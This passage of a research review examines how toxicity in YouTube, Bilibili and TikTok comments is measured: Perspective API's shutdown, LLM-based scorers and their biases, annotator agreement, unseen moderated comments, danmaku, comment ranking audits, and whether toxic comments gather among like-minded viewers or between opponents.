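Jigsaw's Perspective API is the best-known tool for scoring toxicity. According to *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), Jigsaw first trained a large model on many languages and then trained smaller models, one per language, to imitate it. Jigsaw adjusted Perspective's scores to a test set in which half the comments were toxic, so they aren't literal probabilities for an ordinary comment section. If a score of 0.8 were exactly right for that set, a comment with that score would have four-to-one odds of being toxic there. In a comment section where only 5% of comments are toxic, the odds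 would be 4 × 5/95, or a probability of about 17%.

The threshold above which a comment counts as toxic matters as much as the model that scores it. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often used 0.7 or did not report their threshold. Zhang and colleagues used 0.28 for Weibo and 0.20 for Reddit because those values worked best on posts they had labelled themselves. A comment that scored 0.5 would count as toxic in their study but not in many others.

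Some studies avoid thresholds by averaging the scores. In the Bilibili study by Wang and colleagues, the averages for eight groups of videos ranged from 0.12 to 0.16. Many messages with slightly raised scores can produce the same average as a few with very high scores, so these figures don't mean that 12% to 16% of the messages were toxic.

### The end of Perspective and what replaces it

Jigsaw's tool Perspective has been free since 2017 and covers 18 languages. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. It is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as the tool's last day. Jigsaw stopped accepting new requests for access in February and is not helping users move to another tool.

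After Perspective shuts down, nobody will be able to recompute the scores in older studies. Even before the shutdown, rescoring the same text could give different results, because Jigsaw sometimes retrained the model without telling users. When researchers rescored a widely used collection of text prompts with a later version, the number that Perspective labelled toxic fell by 49%. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, so researchers can at least compare new tools with the old one.

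Detoxify is the most popular open-source alternative. Researchers can download it and keep using the same version, which solves the problem of silent changes. But its developers trained it on data that Jigsaw released for three public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. The developers also warn in the documentation that it tends to score swearing as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent.

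Many researchers now use large language models instead. They give the model a definition and perhaps a few examples, then ask it to label each comment. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025) used this method because Perspective doesn't measure severity. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) compared several scorers with human labels on 766 posts and selected GPT-5.4-mini, which had a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

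Zhang and colleagues labelled 4,308 posts from Weibo and Reddit by hand and used them to compare toxicity scorers. In the table, precision is the share of flagged posts that people labelled toxic, and recall is the share of toxic posts that the scorer flagged.

| Scorer | Weibo precision | Weibo recall | Reddit precision | Reddit recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 37% | 58% | 25% | 39% |
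| OpenAI's moderation tool | 41% | 12% | 17% | 6% |
| COLD (built for Chinese) | 81% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84% | 80% | 74% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79% | 72% | 78% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 40% | 90% | 10% |

Perspective did badly even though the team had tuned its thresholds to these posts. The best language models did much better, but GPT-4o missed nine in ten toxic Reddit posts while its smaller version detected most of them. Researchers therefore can't assume that a more capable model will score toxicity more accurately without checking it against human labels. Commercial models can also change or disappear, as Perspective did. Hartmann and colleagues recommend models with public weights and fixed versions.

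### How far people and machines agree

Human labels are an imperfect standard. Cinelli and colleagues had eight trained annotators label about 70,000 YouTube comments as acceptable, inappropriate, offensive or violent. Two annotators labelled each comment, and they agreed on 77% of the comments used for training and 82% of a random sample used for testing.

Some of the roughly 80% agreement between annotators comes from chance. If two people each labelled 80% of comments acceptable at random, both would choose "acceptable" for 64% of them. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the actual disagreement with what chance would produce. It was 0.59 for the training comments and 0.56 for the random sample. An alpha of 0.56 means the annotators disagreed 44% as much as they would have by chance. This measure gives large disagreements (acceptable against violent) more weight than small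 ones.

The classifier trained on these labels agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, with an alpha of 0.55 on the random sample. It was noticeably worse at recognising violent comments, which were rare. Counts of threats alone are therefore less reliable than counts of all unpleasant comments.

Wang and colleagues checked Perspective on Chinese text by comparing it with GPT-4o on 1,854 danmaku and comments from Bilibili. The two tools' toxicity scores had a correlation of 0.55, so either one accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the other (0.55² ≈ 0.30). Wang and colleagues treat this as support for Perspective's reliability, but they didn't compare either tool with human labels, and some of the agreement could come from shared errors, such as missing the same Chinese pun.

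The choice of raters also affects the labels. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!*, collected thousands of Chinese messages that adults had judged harmless but people aged 13 to 21 found toxic. The young people were more tolerant of a remark from a friend or relative than from a stranger. A scorer trained on adults' labels would miss messages that only young people find toxic, which matters on platforms with many teenage users.

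### Dialect, irony, disguised words and missing context

Scorers often rate particular words as toxic regardless of how people use them. In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues cite later studies in which it flagged African-American English too often, along with slurs that members of a minority use among themselves. It also scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. A comparison between countries could therefore reflect how accurate the scorer is in each language more than how commenters behave.

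Chinese users often disguise insults with words that sound like them. One comment in *Lost in Pronunciation*, by Guo, He and colleagues (2025), literally means "This building is sheltered from the wind", but sounds like "This idiot has gone crazy". The team tested language models on 500 comments from the Chinese platform RedNote, half of them offensive. The best model overall, OpenAI's o3-mini, caught 54% of the offensive ones. GPT-4o caught 44%, but only 37% when asked to reason step by step, because it then analysed the literal meaning in more detail. Adding the pronunciation in Latin letters raised GPT-4o's detection rate to 50%.

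Users can also split a character in two or replace it with an emoji, such as a skull for "kill". In *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o mini on ten disguised examples. For two types of disguise, its detection rate rose from under 60% to over 98%, but it also began to flag more than 30% of normal Chinese text, up from 2%. It had apparently learned to flag odd-looking text regardless of its meaning. These tests used models from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models may recognise more disguises, but users keep inventing new ones. Ren and colleagues report that attacks on Bilibili often use memes and jargon that outsiders don't recognise.

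Most scorers use only the words of a comment, so they can also misjudge irony and comments whose meaning depends on the video. "Great parenting" could be praise under a video of a father teaching his daughter to swim and an insult under one where he forgets her at a petrol station. Danmaku depend on context even more, because a comment like "he deserved that" refers to whatever is on screen at that second.

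Most evidence on how much context matters comes from text platforms. *Graphically Speaking* (2025) describes two experiments in which people labelled the same messages with and without the preceding conversation. For 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, context changed 5% of the labels, mostly from non-toxic to toxic. For 8,000 tweets, it cut the share labelled abusive from 18% to 10%. Ignoring context can therefore make a count of toxic messages too low or too high.

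### Why small differences can mislead

Toxic comments are usually a minority, so a scorer with a low error rate can still be wrong about most of the comments it flags. Suppose that 5% of 10,000 comments are toxic, and that a classifier catches 80% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest:

| | Toxic | Not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 475 | 875 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,025 | 9,125 |
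| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The classifier flags 8.75% of all comments, but only 46% of those are toxic. Reporting 8.75% as the level of toxicity would overstate it by three-quarters.

If the error rates are the same everywhere, comparisons between groups are safer than the totals. With a true toxic share of p, the classifier flags

0.80p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.75p

A group with 6% toxic comments would then have 9.5% of its comments flagged, compared with 8.75% for the group with 5%. The true gap of one percentage point shrinks to 0.75, but the group with more toxic comments still has the higher flagged rate.

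Classifier errors can create false differences when error rates vary between groups. Suppose that both groups have 5% toxic comments, but the classifier wrongly flags 7% of harmless comments in the second group because its members use more slang. It would then flag 10.65% of that group's comments, creating a gap of 1.9 points where none exists. A larger sample would only make the false gap look more certain. The difference between 0.12 and 0.16 in the Bilibili study may have arisen this way, because the groups of videos also differed in average message length, from 18 to 42 characters. The differences in toxicity were also not statistically significant.

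Yue and Vance's *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found a false difference of this kind in 1.25 million comments on news sites. Language models tend to mistake the word "you" for hostility. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that human raters considered non-toxic, it flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related word and 51% of those with four or more such words.

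People write "you" more often deep in a thread, where they are answering someone, and Haiku was biased towards labelling comments with "you" as toxic. In Haiku's labels, the toxic share therefore rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of replies, whereas in human raters' labels it fell by 0.12 points. Replacing "you" with "they" throughout a sample removed two-thirds of the distortion. On YouTube or Bilibili, the same bias could exaggerate how toxic replies are compared with danmaku, or how toxic arguments between opponents are compared with chat among fans.

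A model can agree closely with human labels overall and still get the direction of a trend wrong. When asked for a score out of 100, Haiku agreed with people better than Google's Gemma model did, but its toxicity scores rose with depth, while Gemma's correctly fell. Yue and Vance recommend having people label a carefully chosen sample and using those labels to correct the estimated difference itself. In their simulations, 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false rise.

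### Comments that researchers never see

Most datasets contain only the comments that remained after moderation. Suppose users write 1,000 comments on each of two platforms, and 100 on each are toxic. One platform deletes 80 of the toxic comments and the other deletes 20. A researcher who collects the comments afterwards finds 20 toxic comments out of 920 on the first platform (2.2%) and 80 out of 980 on the second (8.2%), although their users behaved identically. The same can happen with two YouTube channels if one owner deletes insults and the other leaves them up.

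Zhang and colleagues removed posts marked as deleted before counting toxic ones, so their figures cover only posts that remained visible on Weibo and Reddit. This is reasonable for measuring what readers encounter, but less so for comparing how hostile the two platforms' users are.

Moderators also remove harmless comments. Yue and Vance used a news archive that, unusually, includes the comments moderators rejected. In this archive, moderators had rejected 4.4% of all the comments that raters considered non-toxic, but only 1.6% of those that started a thread. Because they rejected non-toxic replies more often, an archive without the rejected comments would under-represent replies.

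Researchers can recover some of the missing comments by collecting comments soon after people post them and checking later which have disappeared, but they can't recover those that a filter blocked before publication. Filters also block plain insults more easily than disguised ones, so the toxic comments that remain are disproportionately the ones that automatic scorers tend to miss.

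## How comment sections and danmaku shape what is said

Platforms delete some comments and decide where the rest appear and which ones people see first. These choices could affect how much hostility viewers write and how much of it others read. Researchers have described these designs in some detail, but few have tested how they affect toxic speech.

### Two places to write

An ordinary comment appears below the video or in a separate panel, where it can collect likes and a thread of replies. A danmaku comment is attached to a moment in the video. If a viewer types "he's lying" two minutes and ten seconds into an interview, the platform shows the message at that point to people who watch later. *Reaction or Speculation* (2021) calls this a "pseudo-synchronized viewing experience". Someone watching alone in March sees what strangers wrote in January as if they were all watching together.

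This makes hostile danmaku hard to avoid. Viewers can leave the comment section closed, but danmaku cross the picture unless the viewer turns them off. If somebody mocks a contestant just as she starts to cry, later viewers see the scene and the mockery together.

Danmaku are less suited to long arguments than comment threads. If someone answers "he's lying" with "you're an idiot", the writer of the first message has already watched past that point and may never see the answer. In a comment thread, the same two people can find each other's replies and trade insults for days, although they can also explain themselves or apologise.

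A danmaku must be short enough to read as it moves across the screen, so it has room for an insult but not for an explanation. In the Bilibili study by Wang and colleagues, several groups of users who wrote longer messages and preferred comments to danmaku had lower toxicity scores. Writing comments may have made them less toxic, or calmer people may prefer to write comments.

Bilibili shows user names beside comments but not beside danmaku, as Wu, Sang and colleagues describe in *Danmaku vs. Forum Comments* (2018). Anonymity could encourage insults, because other viewers can't tell who wrote them. It could also discourage feuds and showing off, since nobody can pursue a particular opponent or build a reputation for cruelty. *Exploring the Danmaku Content Moderation on Video-Sharing Platforms* (2024) cites research in which anonymous, positive danmaku helped build a community.

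Wu, Sang and colleagues compared 38,399 danmaku with 16,414 comments posted on 30 popular Bilibili videos in 2017. They found more negative language in the danmaku in total, although there were more than twice as many danmaku as comments. More active users tended to write more positive danmaku, but this pattern did not appear in comments. The study does not show which format is more hostile, because negative messages such as "I can't stop crying" are not necessarily toxic. Wang and colleagues had 160,390 danmaku and 44,366 comments, but they averaged the toxicity scores for each group of videos across both formats, so those averages cannot be used to compare the two.

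### Whether danmaku set the tone for later ones

A viewer who sees ten people mock a contestant may join in. An invented example shows how much one early message could matter. Suppose half of all writers copy the tone of a random earlier danmaku in the same scene, while the rest write what they would have written anyway, which is hostile one time in ten. On average, about 9 of the first 100 messages will be hostile if the first is friendly, and about 20 if it is hostile. Without copying, the first message would change the total by only one, the message itself.

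Real viewers may copy much less than this. The most directly relevant study is *Dynamic analysis of barrage comments on sentimental influence and behavior* (2025), which analysed more than 50,000 danmaku on one promotional video. Its team included Qiao Wang and Mitsuo Yoshida, who also worked on the Bilibili toxicity study. According to the University of Tsukuba's *Emotions Expressed in Real-Time Barrage Comments Relate to Purchasing Intentions*, positive emotion in the danmaku correlated with an intention to buy the product. Viewers also imitated each other's messages in certain scenes, which the university interprets as a sign of emotional contagion.

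Such patterns can arise without contagion. Everyone who writes at 2:10 has just watched the same scene, so fifty people may type "so cute" because a puppy has appeared. *Connecting Generations in the Digital Age*, a study of older influencers on Bilibili, found that reactions closely followed each video's content. Under the last video one influencer posted before he died, viewers' mourning intensified throughout. In *A study of danmu*, the rise and fall of emotion in danmaku for five music videos was more than 80% similar to emotion curves that a model derived from viewers' brain activity. But the model used danmaku sentiment to interpret the brain signals, which may explain some of the similarity.

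An experiment could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning viewers to watch the same scene with either hostile or friendly danmaku and comparing what they write. Data from the promotional video can't separate them, because all its viewers saw the same scenes and whatever danmaku had accumulated by then. The findings also may not apply to hostility, which may spread differently from enthusiasm for a product.

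Danmaku may also influence which videos a platform recommends. *Watch with Me* (2025) followed 15,211 videos for seven days and compared each video with itself on different days. Danmaku with more emotion or more information led to more likes and virtual rewards for the video. Recommendation systems learn from likes, so such danmaku could help a video reach more people. The finding is about emotion in general, so hostile danmaku may not have the same effect.

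### What decides the order of comments

People read comments far more often than they respond to them. Kuaishou's engineers published a month of records from October 2023. In that month, 34,701 users opened comment sections about 16 million times but liked or replied to comments only about a million times. The order of comments therefore affects many readers who leave little trace in the data researchers usually collect.

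YouTube used to show the newest comments first. In 2013 it began ranking them, giving priority to comments from the video's creator, public figures and people the viewer knew on Google+, Google's former social network. Infopackets' *Google Takes Aim at Offensive YouTube Comments* describes the change as an attempt to highlight useful comments instead of removing offensive ones.

"Top comments" on YouTube are now those the company predicts viewers will value and interact with. The signals for this prediction include the comment's text, the writer's name and avatar, the video and the viewer, according to YouTube's *Learn about comments that aren't showing or have been removed*, so two people may see different comments first. The "Top comments" view can also leave out comments that YouTube's software flags as potentially inappropriate. On the web, viewers can switch to "Newest first", as YouTube's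 *View, organize, or delete comments* explains.

Instagram, which carries short videos called Reels, publishes more detail. According to Meta's *Instagram Comments AI system* (updated in April 2026), the system predicts whether a viewer will like a comment, reply to it, scroll past it or report it. It ranks comments higher if people are less likely to report them. An insult that provokes both replies and reports could therefore move up or down, depending on how much weight Instagram gives each prediction. A sly insult that angers people without breaking any rules might rank higher than a crude one.

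Yan and Wu (2026) report in *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* that TikTok shows comments in a single order that viewers can't change. They add that Kuaishou has begun to personalise the order of comments, but the paper they cite describes a system for recommending videos. In that paper, *Comment Staytime Prediction with LLM-enhanced Comment Understanding* (2025), Zhang, Lin and colleagues at Kuaishou predict how long a viewer will spend in a video's comment section. They also train their model to rank comments, but only because this improves its predictions.

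Kuaishou uses the predicted time as one factor in choosing which videos to recommend, so comments can help to promote a video even if a viewer only reads them. In a two-week test on the live platform, the new model increased the time people spent in comment sections by 1.27% and the number of comments they saw by 0.81%. The engineers did not measure toxicity, so their test does not show whether quarrels hold readers longer than friendly discussions do.

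Time spent reading comments is also an ambiguous sign of interest. In Kuaishou's data, people spent less time in the comments when the top five had more likes, a pattern that held up to an average of about 40,000 likes per comment. Zhang, Lin and colleagues suggest that viewers of less developed comment sections have to scroll further to find something they like.

### An audit of TikTok's comment order

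Yan and Wu tested whether TikTok shows different comments to people with different politics. They created 25 automated accounts. Ten imitated left-leaning users, ten imitated right-leaning users and five had no viewing history.

In a pilot, the researchers had accounts passively watch many partisan election videos, but this didn't make TikTok's recommendations partisan enough. For the main experiment, in April 2025, each partisan account searched for five channels by name and watched ten videos from each, every day for three days. The left-leaning accounts searched for channels such as Kamala Harris's and MSNBC's, and the right-leaning ones for channels such as Donald Trump's and Fox News's. The researchers matched the two lists by type of channel and roughly by number of followers.

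An account passed validation if more than 35% of its recommended videos were political and more of them came from its own side than from the other. Seventeen accounts passed, four of them after extra training. Nine leaned left and eight leaned right. On average, 45% of the videos TikTok recommended to left-leaning accounts leaned left and 5% leaned right. For right-leaning accounts, 41% leaned right and 6% leaned left.

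Yan and Wu think searching worked because it expresses a clear intention, whereas people watch videos for many reasons. Searching also took their accounts to the same few channels repeatedly, which may have helped TikTok classify the accounts. But watching alone can be enough in some conditions, as it was for the partisan accounts that Ibrahim and colleagues ran in 2024.

The 17 accounts and the five without a history then opened the comments on 65 election videos from politically neutral channels. Each video had at least 50 comments. GPT-4o labelled a random sample of 50 from each video, and Yan and Wu chose only videos where at least a quarter of the sample leaned left and at least a quarter leaned right.

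For every pair of accounts, they compared the first ten comments in two ways. The Jaccard distance measures whether two accounts see different comments, ignoring their order:

Jaccard distance = 1 − (comments that both accounts see) / (comments that at least one account sees)

The normalised Damerau–Levenshtein distance also takes order into account. It is the smallest number of edits that turns one list into the other, divided by the length of the list. An edit can insert, delete or replace a comment, or swap two neighbouring ones. Suppose that one account sees five comments in the order A, B, C, D, E:

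| What the other account sees | Jaccard distance | Order distance |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C, D, E | 0 | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| E, A, B, C, D | 0 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| A, B, C, D, F | 1 − 4/6 = 0.33 | 1/5 = 0.2 |

In the third row, E has moved from the bottom to the top. That takes two edits, because E must be removed from one position and inserted at another. In the last row, F has replaced E, so the accounts share only four of the six comments shown to either one.

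All the accounts saw almost the same comments. The average Jaccard distance was below 0.08 for every video. Two lists of ten that differ by one comment have a distance of 0.18, so most pairs of accounts probably saw the same ten.

The order of comments varied more, but even identically trained accounts can see slightly different lists. Yan and Wu therefore ranked all pairs of accounts by how much their lists differed, and checked whether pairs from different groups ranked higher than pairs from the same group. Their statistic is 1 if every pair from different groups differs more than every pair from the same group, and about 0 if the groups make no difference. For order, the typical video scored close to 0, but more than a quarter of the videos scored above 0.25. A separate analysis found strong reordering on 14 videos, where randomly reassigning the accounts to groups almost never produced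 differences as large as those observed.

Comment order differed more between left-leaning and right-leaning accounts on videos where the discussion favoured one side. The order each group saw differed more from the order shown to accounts without a history when a video had many comments and a few of them held most of the likes. TikTok has more to rearrange when there are more comments, but these correlations don't explain why it rearranges them.

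To find out whether accounts saw more comments from their own side, the researchers labelled the comments on the 14 strongly reordered videos by hand. They dropped nine of the videos because the displayed comments came almost entirely from one side, so reordering them could make little political difference. The cut-off implies a ratio of at least nine to one, whereas the random samples were no more lopsided than three to one. Part of this gap may come from comparing GPT-4o's labels with human ones. The comments people see first may also be much more one-sided than the full discussion.

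All five remaining videos came from C-SPAN, an American public affairs network. On one, right-leaning accounts saw more right-leaning comments near the top, and left-leaning accounts saw more left-leaning comments in fourth place. On another, right-leaning accounts saw more left-leaning comments in fourth place than left-leaning accounts did. Yan and Wu found a more consistent pattern for right-leaning comments, but they call this part exploratory. They made 100 comparisons (ten positions on five videos for two kinds of comment), so a few could look significant by chance.

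Real users might see larger differences, because the audit's accounts never liked a comment, replied to one or followed anybody. The videos were also at least five months old, and TikTok may reorder comments more while a discussion is still growing. For political content, though, the audit found little evidence that TikTok hides one side's comments from the other.

### Whether ranking lifts toxic comments

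No published study appears to have shown that comment ranking moves toxic comments up on a video platform. Yan and Wu did not measure toxicity. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) measured it under videos that TikTok showed to both teenage and adult accounts, and found that 95% of toxicity scores for comments were below 0.3. But ranking could still favour the few toxic comments. A test would have to compare the toxicity of comments near the top with that of comments further down.

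Wu and Resnick (2021), in *Cross-Partisan Discussions on YouTube*, compared the politics of highly ranked comments with those of all top-level comments. On 64,876 left-leaning videos with more than 20 top-level comments, conservatives wrote 26.3% of all top-level comments but 20.5% of those ranked first. Their share rose to 22.8% at position 20. Liberals' comments on right-leaning videos were also less common among the top 20 than among all top-level comments. Wu and Resnick suggest that YouTube could produce this result without considering politics, because viewers may give more upvotes to comments from their own side.

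The same process could affect insults. Under a left-leaning video, a comment that abuses conservatives may collect upvotes and rise, while one that abuses the video's fans sinks. Readers would see more hostility towards absent opponents and less towards themselves. This is a guess, because Wu and Resnick did not compare the toxicity of higher- and lower-ranked comments.

Researchers have tested comment order more thoroughly on text platforms. *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums* (2024) compared 66 ways of sorting comments on news, combining 11 basic orders with two ways of treating editors' favourite comments and three ways of displaying replies. The study examined which orders favour the comments that readers or editors prefer. Researchers could use the same method for toxicity by scoring how toxic each comment under a video is, sorting the comments by likes,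 replies and date, and comparing the top ten in each order.

A more realistic test would compare YouTube's "Top comments" and "Newest first" views of the same video, both of which researchers can collect. The comparison would still combine the effects of ranking and filtering, because YouTube can leave potentially inappropriate comments out of the top view. The top comments could be less toxic than the newest ones even if the ranking favoured the most provocative of those that remained. To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers would need to compare positions only among comments that appear in both views, and account for older comments having had more time to collect likes.

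## Where toxic comments gather: among the like-minded or between opponents

If filter bubbles cause toxic speech, it should be most common among like-minded audiences, because narrow feeds have supposedly polarised them most. If contact between opponents causes it, it should be most common where the two sides meet. For two videos about a new abortion law, the first explanation predicts more toxic comments on a channel that only conservatives watch, and the second predicts more on a news channel with viewers from both parties.

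To find out whether toxic comments gather among the like-minded or between opponents, researchers need to know which side a commenter is on, who else is in the discussion and whom the comment attacks. A count of toxic comments per video leaves out the target. It doesn't distinguish between "liberals are idiots" on a conservative channel, which insults people who mostly aren't there, and "you're an idiot" written to a liberal, who will probably read it.

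### Groups of viewers on Bilibili

Wang and colleagues looked for toxic groups of users and videos in the comments on a controversial reality show. They searched Bilibili for videos about the show and kept videos with more than ten messages and users who had written more than five. This left 581 videos, 19,184 users and 204,756 messages.

The researchers grouped people by where they commented. They made a table that counted each user's messages on each video, like this invented one:

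| | Ana | Bo | Chen | Dai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recap of episode 3 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Interview with a contestant | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Parody song | 0 | 0 | 7 | 2 |

The recap and the interview belong together because their rows are similar, as do Ana and Bo because their columns are similar. The real table has about 11 million cells, at least 98% of them zero. Wang and colleagues therefore condensed it with principal component analysis, which replaces many columns with a few that keep as much of the variation as possible. They then used K-means clustering, which places a chosen number of centres among the data points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle.

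The result was eight clusters of videos and nine of users. The clusters overlapped somewhat, with a silhouette score of about 0.35 for both sets (1 would mean tight, well-separated clusters, and 0 would mean clusters that run into each other). Wang and colleagues sensibly left toxicity out of the clustering and compared the clusters' toxicity scores only afterwards. These are the video clusters in order of average views:

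| Cluster | Videos | Average views | Average toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78 | 321,372 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 68 | 76,141 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 68 | 72,903 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 54 | 40,868 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 65 | 27,213 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 63 | 19,877 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 109 | 14,237 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 76 | 13,781 | 0.13 |

Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in toxicity between the video clusters (p = 0.127). If toxicity were unrelated to the clusters, differences at least this large would still appear about 13% of the time. The effect size was 0.007 for toxicity, compared with 0.612 for views. Despite this result, they conclude that popularity increases the risk of harmful discussion, and they recommend that platforms slow down commenting on videos whose audience is growing fast.

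However, the test treats the clusters as unordered, so it doesn't account for the tendency of clusters with fewer views to have lower toxicity. The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.9. Eight rounded averages are too few to prove anything, but testing whether toxicity rises with views across all 581 videos might detect a relationship that the comparison of clusters missed.

The differences in toxicity between user clusters were statistically significant but very small. Average toxicity ranged from 0.141 to 0.160, and the effect size was 0.006, so a user's cluster explains about 0.6% of the variation in toxicity ranks. Wang and colleagues describe three of the clusters as "mainstream rational participants" and two as "reactive entertainment users", and suggest that platforms treat them differently. But when the clusters are weighted by number of users, both groups have an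 average toxicity of 0.148.

The paper also concludes that toxic interactions emerge where high exposure coincides with "homogeneous audiences", but the homogeneity is in the videos' categories. Cluster 3, for example, consists mostly of entertainment talk, and its audience could still be bitterly divided over who behaved badly on the show. Wang and colleagues had no data on commenters' opinions or on what Bilibili recommended to them, so the study can't distinguish between the bubble and contact explanations.

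### Commenting on the other side's videos

Cinelli and colleagues separated commenters into sides in their study of Italian YouTube comments about COVID-19. The Italian communications regulator provided a list of channels that spread misinformation. These made up 17 of the 7,157 channels in the data and received about 8% of the comments. The researchers called them "questionable" and the rest "reliable", then measured each user's leaning by the share of their comments on questionable channels.

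Reliable and questionable channels had similar proportions of toxic comments. Users who leaned towards reliable channels wrote a higher proportion of toxic comments, with about 23% unacceptable, compared with 17% for users who leaned towards questionable channels. Users of both leanings mostly avoided toxic language on their own side's videos, but on the other side's videos they split into a mostly civil group and a mostly toxic one. Cinelli and colleagues conclude that people are more prone to toxic language among their opponents.

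This supports the contact explanation, but part of the split may arise because people wrote so few comments on the other side. The analysis covered people who wrote at least three-quarters of their comments, but not all of them, on one side. Someone with nine comments on her own side and one on the other can only be 0% or 100% toxic on the other side, while her score on her own side can fall in between. Even people who were equally toxic on both sides would therefore seem to split into two groups when they commented on the other side. Comparing the average toxicity of all comments people made on their own side with that of all comments they made on the other would avoid this problem. The analysis also left out anyone who never commented on the other side, although the bubble explanation is mainly about such people.

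Cinelli and colleagues found that only 0.3% of users were "pure haters", who posted nothing but hateful comments. Users who wrote only or mostly violent comments had posted fewer than five comments each. Most toxic comments therefore came from people who also wrote harmless ones, so the situation could affect how they behaved.

In *Cross-Partisan Discussions on YouTube*, Wu and Resnick studied political parties instead of reliable and questionable sources. They collected 134 million comments by 9.3 million users on 274,241 American political videos from January to August 2020. To infer users' political leanings, they trained a neural network on comments by 162,102 users who had made their leaning clear through partisan hashtags, links or channel subscriptions. They then applied the network to everyone else and kept only predictions with a probability of at least 95%. This classified about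 70% of users, who wrote 92% of the comments. On users whose leaning was already known, predictions this confident were right 94% of the time for liberals and 97% for conservatives.

Comment sections were less closed than the filter bubble explanation implies. Among people with at least ten comments, 82% of conservatives and 62% of liberals had commented on at least one video from the other side. The typical conservative posted 22% of their comments on left-leaning videos, while the typical liberal posted only 5% of theirs on right-leaning ones. Some channels did resemble echo chambers. Liberals wrote about 3% of the comments on Timcast, an independent right-leaning channel, compared with 31% of those on Fox News.

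Wu and Resnick then scored random samples of 100,000 comments with Perspective, counting scores above 0.7 as toxic. These are the results for root comments, which respond to the video and not to another comment:

| Commenter | On left-leaning videos | On right-leaning videos |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 15.73% toxic | 16.31% toxic |
| Conservatives | 15.77% toxic | 14.44% toxic |

Both groups' comments were toxic slightly more often on the other side's videos, by 0.6 percentage points for liberals and 1.3 for conservatives. These differences fit the contact explanation, but they are small compared with the 14% to 16% of comments that were toxic on their own side's videos. Conservatives wrote about a quarter of the root comments on left-leaning videos and were toxic about as often as liberals there, so probably only about a quarter of the toxic root comments came from conservatives and most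 came from liberals.

These figures combine all channels with the same leaning. Comparing Timcast with Fox News would be a better test, because both lean right but only Fox News has many opponents in its comment section. Conservatives should be more toxic on Timcast if bubbles matter most, and on Fox News if contact with opponents matters most. However, the channels' presenters and moderation could also explain a difference.

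### Insulting people who aren't there

Lee and Kim (2026), in *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments*, examined whom toxic comments attack. They collected 1.85 million root comments from the two weeks after the September 2024 presidential debate between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. The comments were on 2,920 videos from 160 partisan channels. About 61% of commenters wrote only on liberal channels and 28% only on conservative ones. The 11.5% who wrote on both produced a third of all comments.

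Comments by people who crossed between liberal and conservative channels had an average toxicity score of 0.247, compared with 0.252 for people who stayed on liberal channels and 0.215 for those who stayed on conservative ones. The difference between those who crossed and those who stayed on liberal channels was not statistically significant. Lee and Kim give "Trump is a fugitive from the law" as an example of a comment that scored about 0.25. A typical comment at about 0.21 was a question about what spice goes best with liberal tears, so the groups' average comments were similarly hostile in substance. This is weak evidence against both the idea that toxicity gathers among the like-minded and the idea that it gathers between opponents, since people who stayed on one side were not consistently more or less toxic than people who crossed.

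Lee and Kim then selected the most toxic tenth of the comments and kept those from people who had written at least three of them. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 identified whom each of the remaining 62,598 comments attacked. Its answers overlapped with human labels by 72%, while two human coders overlapped by 87%. The researchers then classified each person by the side she attacked more often:

| Where the person commented | Mostly attacked liberals | Mostly attacked conservatives |
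|---|---|---|
| Only liberal channels | 6.9% | 92.5% |
| Only conservative channels | 69.2% | 30.0% |
| Both | 29.3% | 69.6% |

Most of the repeat offenders who stayed on one side's channels attacked the other side in front of an audience that mostly agreed with them, as the bubble explanation requires. The targets included Trump and Harris, whom people can insult on any channel without meeting a supporter. Like-minded audiences can therefore produce many toxic comments. But Lee and Kim had no data on recommendations, so they could not test whether narrow feeds had made these people hostile.

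People who used both kinds of channel made up 46% of the repeat offenders, four times their share of all commenters. But they wrote about eight comments each, compared with about two for everyone else, which gave them many more chances to write three very toxic ones. The 46% figure is therefore weaker support for the contact explanation than it seems. Lee and Kim classified 94% of these repeat offenders as "partisan warriors", a term for people who go to the other side's channels to attack it. However, the definition included anyone who commented on both sides' channels and mostly attacked one side, even if all their insults were on their own side's channels.

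The channel mattered more than the wording of the video's title. At first, toxic titles seemed to deter warriors from liberal channels but not conservative ones. Once Lee and Kim accounted for differences between individual channels, this contrast disappeared, and toxic titles were associated with slightly fewer warriors overall. The researchers suggest that hostile commenters gather on channels with particular habits and audiences.

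### Replies to opponents

The evidence for the contact explanation is stronger when people reply to each other directly. Wu and Resnick compared replies according to the politics of both people involved:

| Reply | On left-leaning videos | On right-leaning videos |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal to liberal | 12.12% toxic | 13.42% toxic |
| Liberal to conservative | 18.24% toxic | 15.31% toxic |
| Conservative to liberal | 15.24% toxic | 17.15% toxic |
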